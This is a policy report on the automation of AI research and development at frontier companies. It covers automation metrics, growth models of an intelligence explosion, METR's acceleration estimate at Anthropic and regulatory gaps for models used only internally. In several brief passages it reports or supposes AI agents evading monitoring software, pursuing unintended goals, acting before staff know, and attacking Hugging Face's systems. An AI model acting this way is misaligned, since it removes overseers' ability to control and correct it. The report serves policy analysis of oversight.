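# Policy implications of highly automated AI research and development beyond transparency

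## What automated AI research is and which policy questions it raises

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that improves AI systems. AI R&D automation means using AI systems to do some of that work. Frontier companies, which develop some of the most capable AI models, already do this every day. Their staff use the newest models for coding, testing and analysis, often before customers have access to them. Policy discussion has mostly concerned what these companies should disclose about the practice. Open questions about what governments should do with that information include how to regulate AI used inside companies, and how to handle the supply of chips and relations between states.

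### What the work consists of

A modern AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of learned numbers, its weights. A company produces the weights in a training run, in which many chips adjust them using huge quantities of data. Much of the research happens before and after this run. For example, a researcher might suspect that a different mix of data would make the model better at mathematics. She designs a small experiment to check, writes the code, collects the data, watches the run for crashes and interprets the results. Ideas that succeed in these experiments go into the next big training run. The finished model then goes through evaluations, which test what it can do and how it misbehaves.

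In *When AI Builds AI*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) sort these tasks by the two main research jobs at a frontier company. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing power. Research engineers write and debug code, keep experiments running and build datasets. The split matters for policy because current AI systems are much better at the engineers' tasks than at the scientists'.

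Toner and colleagues limit AI R&D to work on capabilities, while *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) also includes research on safety and security. Under the wider definition, automation can speed up the development of safeguards as well as of more powerful models, and its effects depend in large part on which it speeds up more.

### Assistance, delegation and full automation

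In AI-assisted research, a person does the work and an AI system helps with part of it. For example, a researcher asks a chatbot for a few lines of code to draw a graph, then pastes them into her own file.

With delegation, a person supplies the goal and the system finds the method. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives an example. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the computing cluster. In about two hours, Claude isolated the debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix, which the company says would normally take two or three days. Engineers use the term "agent" for a system that can work through many steps like this, running code as it goes.

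Full automation means that AI systems drive the whole process. There is no real example yet, but a hypothetical system might discover overnight that the current model handles long documents badly, choose that as the problem to fix, try several solutions, and train and deploy a new version before the staff learn of it in the morning.

The loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same, is often called recursive self-improvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and a second Mint explainer together show that some companies use the term for any contribution by AI to the next model, while others reserve it for a process without people. AI has been contributing to new models for years, as the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun told Mint. Nobody claims to have a process that runs without people. An intelligence explosion goes further still and is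 an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less.

### How much companies have automated

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The company counts lines that reach production and that it can trace to Claude. Its leaders have publicly given a higher estimate of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

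In September Anthropic published a measure of AI involvement in its research that covers more than code. It uses a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no person in the loop). At AL3, "collaborates", AI can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint, Anthropic put 26% of its AI R&D at the "leads" level in August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% at "collaborates" or above. It placed none at AL5. Anthropic based these ratings on Slack messages and other internal records.

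OpenAI uses a different measure. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what the agents produced. OpenAI also counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. That figure measures running time, as Jungco (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, so it includes hours in which an agent makes no progress. A third measure is the share of code that AI writes, which TechSpot reports has risen at Google from 25% in October 2024 to 75%.

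These figures can't be compared directly, because one is a count of lines of code, another a rating of task autonomy, and a third a total of hours. All of them come from companies that have an incentive to impress customers and investors. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the policy institute RAND, no frontier company systematically reports how much of its models' improvement comes from ideas generated by AI. The figures also don't show how much faster research now moves, which is harder to measure. Still, they point in the same direction, and the companies themselves acknowledge limits. Sarma and colleagues found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

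The models' main weakness is judgement. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had made a poor decision, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the human's in 64% of cases for the best model in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. On another 127 moments, at which the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models could therefore often improve on a bad human decision but seldom on a good one, at least as judged by another copy of Claude.

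### Two ways in which the risk rises

Toner and colleagues describe two routes from automation to harm. In the first, people understand and control less of the research. Researchers already struggle to understand fully what AI systems produce. As agents do more, the volume of code and experiments grows, people have less time to check each item, and competition discourages them from slowing down. At Anthropic, human review already became the bottleneck once Claude produced code in bulk. The company's monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further automated review, and around 50 of them reach a person.

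Unnoticed problems could range from ordinary bugs to a more speculative risk, that an AI system acquires unwanted goals in training and uses its role in the research to pursue them. Chan and colleagues track such risks through the "oversight gap", which is the oversight the research needs minus the oversight people achieve. Automation affects both and can narrow or widen the gap. Agents leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not tolerate. Researchers freed from routine coding could spend the time on checking or, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, on making models more capable, which would increase the need for oversight. If a company needs far fewer researchers, a handful of people also make the decisions about dangerous capabilities, with fewer colleagues in a position to object.

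Second, if automation speeds up AI progress, everyone outside the research process has less time to notice a new capability, understand it and respond. Workers need years to retrain, and legislatures and courts follow their own schedules. Faster progress may also bring defensive tools sooner, so it matters a great deal whether those tools arrive before the capabilities they defend against. Chan and colleagues give a reason to worry that they won't, because safety is harder to measure than capability and so may be harder to automate. Toner and colleagues add that the gap between the best model inside a company and the best one on sale could grow, in which case outsiders would be reacting to systems the company had already surpassed.

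Either problem can occur without the other. A company might automate slowly and still lose track of its own codebase, or it might automate fast and understand everything it did but leave the legislature years behind. Rules about how a company supervises its agents address the first problem and do little for the second. A government can't safely wait for full automation before acting on either. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of an Anthropic risk report, faults the company's argument for overlooking the possibility that research accelerates substantially before that point.

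### Transparency, and the list beyond it

Transparency, in this debate, means disclosing indicators, incidents and risk practices. An indicator might be the share of research that AI leads, or the gap between a company's internal and public models. An incident might be an agent evading its controls. Risk practices are the tests a company runs and the safeguards it promises to apply at given levels of danger. Companies can disclose this information to the public or, for sensitive details, only to a government agency. Disclosure alone does not require anyone to change what they do. California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already require or encourage some disclosure, though Toner and colleagues judged that both reveal little about how far R&D automation has gone.

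The CSET report ends with a shorter list of what automation means for other areas of policy, starting with company risk management. Toner and colleagues call it crucial for internal deployment, which is a company's use of its own model, whether or not the model is ever released. Several companies' risk management frameworks treat R&D automation as a trigger for stricter safeguards, but those frameworks are new. A law written around products on the market may miss internal use. The EU AI Act, for instance, may not reach internal deployments outside the EU.

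The next policy area is resilience, which includes stronger defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks, emergency plans for a sudden jump in capabilities, and preparation for labour market upheaval. Toner and colleagues call these measures low-regret because they would be worth having even if progress is slower than feared.

If AI agents do the research, a company with more computing power can run more copies of them or run them faster, so its lead in chips becomes a lead in research. Controls on computing power could therefore let the United States and its allies slow down competitors' automation. The United States might also use its intelligence services to learn what is happening inside foreign companies that are outside its jurisdiction and disclose nothing voluntarily.

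The last item is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They have tended to trail the best proprietary models closely. If gains compound inside a few companies, the gap could grow, and policies that assume a small gap would stop working.

The points about compute and open-weight models assume that AI research will become very highly automated. The case for better risk management doesn't depend on that assumption, because research agents already have what Sarma and colleagues call "insider-level access" to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models.

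### Why the workshop recommended so little

In July 2025, CSET held a day-and-a-half closed-door meeting with people from frontier companies, government, academia and civil society. Participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and warranted preparation, but they disagreed widely about how likely it was. Some expected rapid progress towards systems far beyond human ability, while others expected a plateau at which AI still fell short in important respects. They also disagreed about whether a system that excels at AI research would be good at much else, or would first need slow, costly data-gathering in every new field. This second disagreement matters in practice because a delay between advances in the laboratory and their effects outside it would give governments time to act.

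The workshop found that evidence might not settle in advance how fast AI will progress. Toner and colleagues give the example of models that struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Sceptics could see this as a limit on general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress could see a fault in the software tools that would soon be fixed. Anthropic's later figures, which rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, could likewise reflect the start of a steep curve or just the easiest quarter of the work. Given this uncertainty, participants showed most interest in transparency, which people who disagree about the future can still support, and the report offered options rather than strong recommendations. This is a reasonable place to start, but policymakers who wait for data to resolve the disagreement may not act until the outcome has already occurred.

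### What the debate has added since

The CSET report treats competition mainly as a force that pushes companies to automate quickly. In 2026, competition also became a policy problem itself. Anthropic argued in June that a slowdown would probably be good if it could work, but that a company that stops alone mostly changes which company leads. That leaves governments to decide whether rivals may coordinate and how they could check on each other.

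This raises the question of pacing, or deliberately limiting how fast automated research advances capabilities, which CSET's list does not include. By September 2026, OpenAI had written that rapid recursive self-improvement was not necessarily an outcome to pursue. It had also paused part of its training after its agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When OpenAI later restricted work on one model, researchers moved much of the freed compute to other models, which suggests that limiting a single model may barely slow a company's research overall.

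The other addition concerns what powers overseers should have, which the CSET list covers only with the phrase "establish oversight". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had supported transparency laws in 2025, wrote in June 2026 that it was time for binding regulation, and compared AI with cars, aircraft and drugs. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that the company also plans to take in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to that of its own employees. Anthropic would grant this access voluntarily, and there is disagreement over whether a public body should be able to demand it or order a project to stop. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang have argued that companies will pace themselves safely, and President Trump has rejected new rules outright.

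## How fast AI progress could become

Governments can probably adapt their existing rules if automation speeds up AI progress only a little, but an intelligence explosion would leave them almost no time to do so. Estimates of how much faster progress could become rely mostly on economic models of full automation, which has not happened. An outside measurement of the current pace now exists for one company, Anthropic.

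### The feedback loop

Suppose a company's newest model can do a research engineer's work. The company runs thousands of copies, which is like hiring thousands of engineers. The copies find better training methods, which the company uses to build the next model. That model can do more of the job, or needs less computing power to do it, so the same chips support a larger workforce. The larger workforce then improves the model after that.

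*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this loop could run on software improvements alone. Its authors come from universities, policy institutes and companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper concentrates on software because a company can put a better model to work almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years to manufacture and install. Technology has fed back into its own development before. For example, better chips run better tools for designing chips. This loop may differ in how much of the work AI does, because as AI's share grows, each improvement speeds up more of the research.

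The automated workforce could be very large. AI models produce text in tokens, fragments about the size of a short word, and OpenAI has the computing power to generate roughly 10 trillion a day. In one set of research tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. If that counts as one researcher's working day, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. By comparison, frontier companies employ thousands of people. But the estimate assumes that AI systems match human experts, that they need no more computing power to run than today's systems, and that OpenAI reserves none of its capacity for customers.

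If AI research were fully automated, efficiency gains at the current rate would multiply the automated research workforce by 100 within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, though, because the remaining problems get harder.

### Returns to research effort

The supplement to the paper by Chan and colleagues weighs these two forces with an equation from the economics of innovation. Software quality, A, covers both efficiency and capability. E is the effective amount of research labour:

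dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left-hand side is the speed at which software quality improves. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is below 1, they make less than twice as much because they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) sets how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves.

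While people do the research, E depends on how many of them a company can hire. After full automation, the AI systems are the workforce, and Chan and colleagues assume that software twice as good supplies twice as much labour. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises over time only if λ is larger than β. The returns to research effort, r, express this as a ratio:

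r = λ / β

Suppose software quality now doubles every 4.5 months. If r is exactly 1, the extra labour just makes up for the harder problems, and every later doubling also takes 4.5 months. If r is below 1, the doublings might take six months, then eight, then longer, and progress slows even though AI does all the work. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

Ho and Whitfill, whose estimates Chan and colleagues use, studied three subfields of AI research and estimated central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% credible intervals, which have a 90% probability of containing the true value, are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three include values below 1, at which the loop would fade, so the data don't rule out that outcome.

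Chan and colleagues average these estimates to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next three take 3.4, 2.6 and 2 months. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

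This result holds only if AI systems already do all of the research, r stays at its estimated level, and no shortage of computing power or data slows progress. The 17 months are therefore counted from full automation, whenever that happens.

The speed depends on λ and β themselves, not just on r. If both were half as large, r would stay the same, but reaching the tenfold pace would take about 32 months by the same method. The average λ of 1.40 looks high. It means that doubling the workforce makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's warning that extra researchers may duplicate each other's efforts.

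### What could slow the loop

In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, sustaining the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. The estimates of r are meant to capture this effect for AI, but they could be too high or too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who published papers in a field, which is a rough proxy. Their data also come from years in which computing power grew quickly. Some software ideas help much more at large scale, so some gains attributed to researchers may really have needed more chips, which would make r too high. However, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training and the possibility that one brilliant researcher is worth more than any number of mediocre ones. Both omissions would make r too low.

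Economists have tested equations like this on growth of a few per cent a year, but Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether the equations hold at the rates an intelligence explosion would produce. The equation gives infinite progress in finite time if r stays above 1, but r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits. There is no good estimate of how much progress is possible before then.

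Data could run short much sooner. The supply of text on the internet is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, companies have partly escaped this limit by letting models attempt problems and learn from whether the attempts succeed. This method suits AI research, since an agent can change code and quickly check whether the result improved. It suits biology less, because feedback may require slow and costly experiments.

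Tasks that resist automation could also limit the overall speedup. If AI did nine-tenths of a project instantly but a person still needed the usual time for the final tenth, the project would be only ten times faster. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work by Davidson and others in which growth can still explode if automation spreads quickly enough through both software and hardware research. But they have no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks matter. Anthropic has had difficulty getting Claude to improve on good human decisions, which suggests that research judgement could be one of these tasks.

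Training time also limits the pace of progress. A frontier training run can last three months or more, and adding researchers doesn't shorten it. If progress were ten times faster than today, the field would advance as much during a three-month run as it now does in two and a half years. Companies could repeatedly improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch, or find methods that reach the same ability with less training. Nobody has shown how far either approach can go. Computing power for experiments may be another limit, but the evidence is mixed.

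None of these frictions clearly prevents an intelligence explosion, but the data are not good enough to dismiss any of them. Chan and colleagues judged in September 2026 that the productivity gains from AI had not yet reached the level needed to start such an explosion, but that newer systems were probably getting close.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on the current pace is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR's staff spent the 11 weeks to 29 October examining test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, headcount and internal surveys, and interviewing about 15 Anthropic employees. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, so readers have to take much of the assessment on trust.

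METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the summary, in which METR adds that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The team based this range on its judgement of all the evidence, and some members disagreed.

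A narrower calculation uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Anthropic had published a lower figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's estimate is higher because it includes new, unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these finished training between July and October. The unreleased models strongly affect the estimate. Even thezvi, who finds the acceleration unsurprising, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump and otherwise no change of pace.

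METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of it. On the simplest reading, if the pace doubled, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. Other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025. Employees mostly used AI as an assistant, and METR understood that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers described early signs that it soon might.

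The result also depends on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow, which would make its recent progress look faster. METR lists this among the ways it might have overestimated the acceleration, along with the index's focus on tasks whose answers are easy to check. METR might also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had recently risen again and the index has at times understated how much models improved in real use.

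METR saw no limit in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this, because its view of the possible limits changed several times during the assessment.

### How much staff reports add

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model put their productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI, about double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. People gave them with little thought, and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. She may spend the saved time on less important work, or wait for computing power that colleagues are also using.

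In a wider survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but estimated that the value of their work rose by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. Before the November assessment, Anthropic had reported a fourfold productivity gain among staff using an earlier model. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that this gain was very unlikely to be as useful as having every employee do everything, including thinking and meetings, four times as fast.

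Code output is somewhat firmer evidence. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, ran this figure through several standard economic models, and each implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. Even if he is right, diminishing returns could keep progress from speeding up as much as researchers' output.

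Anthropic's account has moved closer to METR's. Its public risk report in August acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher value plausible. METR derived a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. After METR's report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of its conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised that the company would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, according to *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026).

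### One jump or continuing acceleration

A doubling in the pace of AI progress isn't enough to show that there is a feedback loop. Epoch AI found that the best score on its own index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, when AI did little of the research. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, and with more use of training by trial and error. A new method can therefore nearly double the rate of progress without help from automation, and the pace may then hold steady at its new level.

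In a separate analysis of four measures of capability, Epoch AI found acceleration in three and none in the fourth. For the three that accelerated, separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models fitted best. The trend for reasoning models started with a one-off jump and was two to three times as steep as the other. These analyses mostly cover an earlier period than METR's, so they don't contradict its finding, but they show that a single rise in pace is weak evidence of an intelligence explosion. If the loop is working, both the pace and the share of progress due to AI should keep rising.

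Benchmarks may not reliably detect faster AI progress. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, cites a METR test that estimates the length of programming tasks a model can complete. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test. Lee also points out that most benchmarks use self-contained tasks with clear answers, while real work often involves other people, changing goals and disagreement over whether the result is good.

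At the other extreme, thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extends Anthropic's automation figures and finds it plausible that automation will be nearly complete by the end of 2027. These forecasts extrapolate from a short series of company ratings through the hardest part of the work. The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that AI has probably made research at one frontier company substantially faster while people still direct it. It doesn't yet show what r is, because the equation describes a company whose workforce is entirely automated.

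### What a faster pace does to audits and laws

Even the pace that METR measured would be a problem for institutions that work on fixed schedules. The table shows how much progress, counted in years at the old pace, would occur between an auditor's annual visits to a company and during the two years that a law might take from first draft to entry into force.

| Pace of progress | Between two annual audits | During a two-year legislative process |
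|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 1 year | 2 years |
| Twice the old pace | 2 years | 4 years |
| Ten times the old pace | 10 years | 20 years |

If AI progress became twice as fast, an auditor would have to visit every six months to keep the progress between visits to no more than what used to take a year. If it became ten times as fast, the auditor would have to visit about every five weeks.

The table assumes a steady pace, but an accelerating one would be harder to handle. In Chan and colleagues' central case, the first 12 months after full automation would bring only about as much progress as 17 months at the starting pace. Auditors doing an annual review at that point might find little cause for alarm. If the pace then rose to ten times its starting level and stayed there, the next 12 months would bring about seven and a half years of progress. If a law were drafted on the day of full automation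 and took effect two years later, almost nine years of progress would have happened in between.

More frequent audits would help only up to a point, because a thorough audit takes time. METR's audit at Anthropic took 11 weeks. At ten times the old pace, a company would make about two years' worth of progress during an audit of that length.

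## Rules for AI systems used only inside companies

Most AI rules start to apply when a company releases a product. A company that automates its research has good reason to use its strongest model to develop the next one before releasing it, possibly for months, and it may never sell the research model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August that it had an internal system called Model 2 that it does not plan to release. The Indian Express lists Model 2 among the three unreleased systems behind the acceleration that METR measured. A law that applies only after release would not have covered any of them.

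### Why release is a poor trigger

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, trace the problem to the rules for ordinary products. Those rules are based on the assumption that a company develops a product and then sells it, and that the danger begins with the sale. This is roughly true of simple appliances, but an AI research agent can do damage before anyone outside the company has heard of it, and its work also shapes every later model.

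Company staff often use a less restricted version of an AI model than customers do. Companies keep "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, because refusals get in the way of research. Staff can also let a model read private code, launch training runs and direct other AI systems. An employee with the right permissions could then use it to cause harm, either deliberately or through a badly written instruction. Safeguards can also be missing when contractors use a model. The Next Web reports that Anthropic ran 133 million chats with contractors while its filters against bioweapon assistance were off, from May 2025 to April 2026.

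Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, is more likely to cause a catastrophe through the company's own use of a model than through customers' use.

Regulators also know much less about internal models. When a product is on sale, users complain about it, researchers test it and journalists write about it, whether or not the company cooperates. None of this happens with a model that only employees can see. In other industries, regulators get involved before a product is sold. Kwon and Casper note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear plants, and that drug companies must send their trial plans to the Food and Drug Administration before testing begins.

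### One unreleased model under existing law

Suppose a large AI company in San Francisco finishes training a model in January and has no plans to release it. The company gives the model access to its code and has it run experiments for the next model. In February, staff retrain the model on the company's codebase. In March, they connect it to a group of other agents. In April, one copy gets around the software that monitors it.

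Whether the EU AI Act applies depends first on where the company uses the model. The Act probably applies if engineers in a Paris office use it, because it covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use. The rules for general-purpose models refer only to placing a model on the market. But one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, treats a model as on the market once its provider has built it into a system and put that system into service. Connecting a model to code and research tools would usually count. The Act exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that work on a commercial model shouldn't qualify. These conclusions are interpretations of the text, and key boundaries remain untested.

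Toner and colleagues warned that the Act may not apply at all if a company keeps its model on American servers for American staff. A company could keep its research agents out of its European offices and sell only the finished successor in Europe. The Act would cover the successor, but only after the research model had finished its work. This arrangement would be a very small burden for a company with few researchers in Europe.

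Where the Act does apply, companies that have signed the code of practice must assess serious risks throughout the model's life, including before release. They set their own risk levels and decide which risks are acceptable. The most informative document under the code is a detailed report on each model, with test results, which is due when the company places the model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that for a purely internal model, the regulator would mostly receive a high-level description of the company's safety process. This seems to conflict with their reading of the recital. If building the model into a research tool counts as placing it on the market, the detailed report should also be due, although a company would have an obvious interest in arguing that it isn't.

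California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, explicitly covers internal use. The public report on a new model is still due only when the company makes it available to someone else. But a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. It must review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively internally", and send the state a confidential summary of those risks every quarter. The law doesn't define "extensively". The San Francisco company could say in January that a few dozen researchers are just testing the model, and by March most of its experiments might depend on it, with no clear day when testing became use.

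New York's RAISE Act has nearly identical provisions and the same undefined word. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It requires large developers to register with the state's Department of Financial Services and renew every two years. The state will therefore know which companies to ask, but not which models they are running. The law covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, so it would not cover a model developed and used entirely in California.

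The table shows what the company would be legally required to do at each stage if it used the model in all three places and both state laws were in force.

| Event | EU code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use begins in January | High-level safety framework; detailed model report disputed | Risk review once use is "extensive"; confidential quarterly summaries | Same as California, plus registration |
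| Staff retrain the model and connect it to other agents | New assessment if the company considers the change material | Disclosure if the change meets the company's own criteria | Same as California |
| A copy evades monitoring and causes a serious incident | Incident report, even if the company never releases the model | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same emergencies |

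The changes in February and March would be the easiest to overlook. The company could describe each one as minor, although together they might turn a coding assistant into a system that runs much of the research. A quarterly summary would eventually follow, but it would not have to include the test data, and neither state has an independent way to check it. Kwon and Casper compare such summaries to snapshots of a moving target.

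An employee might also reveal the April incident. California protects whistleblowers, but only those whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An ordinary research engineer who noticed the problem might not qualify. New York's law has no equivalent protection.

Kwon and Casper examine the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025. It would require developers to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request. The penalty for refusing is a ban on deployment, which the bill defines as giving someone outside the company access to the system. A company with no plans to release its research model could therefore refuse and lose nothing. The department would also have to know that the model existed before it could request it. Chan and colleagues see a similar weakness in current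 reporting rules, which either cover internal research inadequately or don't specify what companies should measure.

### Anthropic's own threshold

A company's own rules can apply to an AI system before release because the company writes them and already knows what it is running. Anthropic, for example, sets a threshold for automated research in its Responsible Scaling Policy, where it commits to safeguards at given levels of danger.

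Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the line as the point at which AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to make two years of progress in one year. By then, the company plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its own AI development. By this description, crossing the line calls for better protection but does not stop the research.

Anthropic sets its own threshold for automated research and decides whether it has crossed it. It revised the threshold between its February and August risk reports. It has also had trouble measuring where it stands relative to the threshold. According to METR's review of the February report, Anthropic's models had become too capable for most of its tests of autonomous work. The company therefore relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff members.

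In August, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached the early warning threshold. METR checked this claim as part of its investigation at the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models "had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". These findings are compatible because an early warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high.

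After reading her colleagues' assessment and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed already (quoted by thezvi).

The disagreement is partly about what to count. If the threshold refers to the total pace of progress, Anthropic is right at it by METR's central estimate for October. If it refers only to the 80% of the increase that METR attributes to AI, as Rodriguez's description suggests, the figure would be about 1.8, just below the threshold. METR's range is wide enough that the company could be above or below the threshold on either reading. With this much uncertainty, who judges whether a company has crossed the threshold matters about as much as where it is set.

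Timing is another weakness, because outsiders who can confirm an early warning only months later have little time to act on it. METR published its view 16 weeks after the date it was judging. At twice the old pace, Anthropic would have made more than seven months' worth of progress in that time, and according to The Indian Express, it finished training two more models after Model 2.

Companies may also change a threshold when they reach it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi predicts that if a frontier company's model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find another way to ignore the event. He also expects that a company would treat an obviously risky model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically hadn't. In both cases, the safeguards would depend on the judgement of the company's leaders rather than on the policy. He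 would prefer companies to honour their thresholds even when they think a particular case shouldn't count.

Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish has promised an analysis, which should say where the company stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy and describe new safety and security measures. ETV Bharat reports that he also defended the heavy redactions in METR's assessment. He argued that the redacted evidence was commercially sensitive and could show others who wanted to go faster how to do so. The second reason is a serious argument against publishing the evidence, but not against showing it to a government agency with proper security. thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks Congress should want to read the full assessment.

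### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic has made further disclosures because it wants to sell shares to the public, which US securities law allows only after a company files a registration statement. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. In it, the company warns that its use of AI in research could advance its models' capabilities "more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement corresponding safety" measures, as quoted in *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*.

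CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes two risks of using AI models to help build their successors. The models could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", and new models could arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate them and add safeguards.

Companies going public routinely list everything that might go wrong, Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News. The warnings also protect the company if investors later sue, so they are weak evidence that Anthropic expects these problems soon. But they show that the company considers safety work falling behind automated research a risk its investors should know about. Securities law required this disclosure for the benefit of shareholders, and a private company with the same risks would not have had to make it.

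### Duties before internal use

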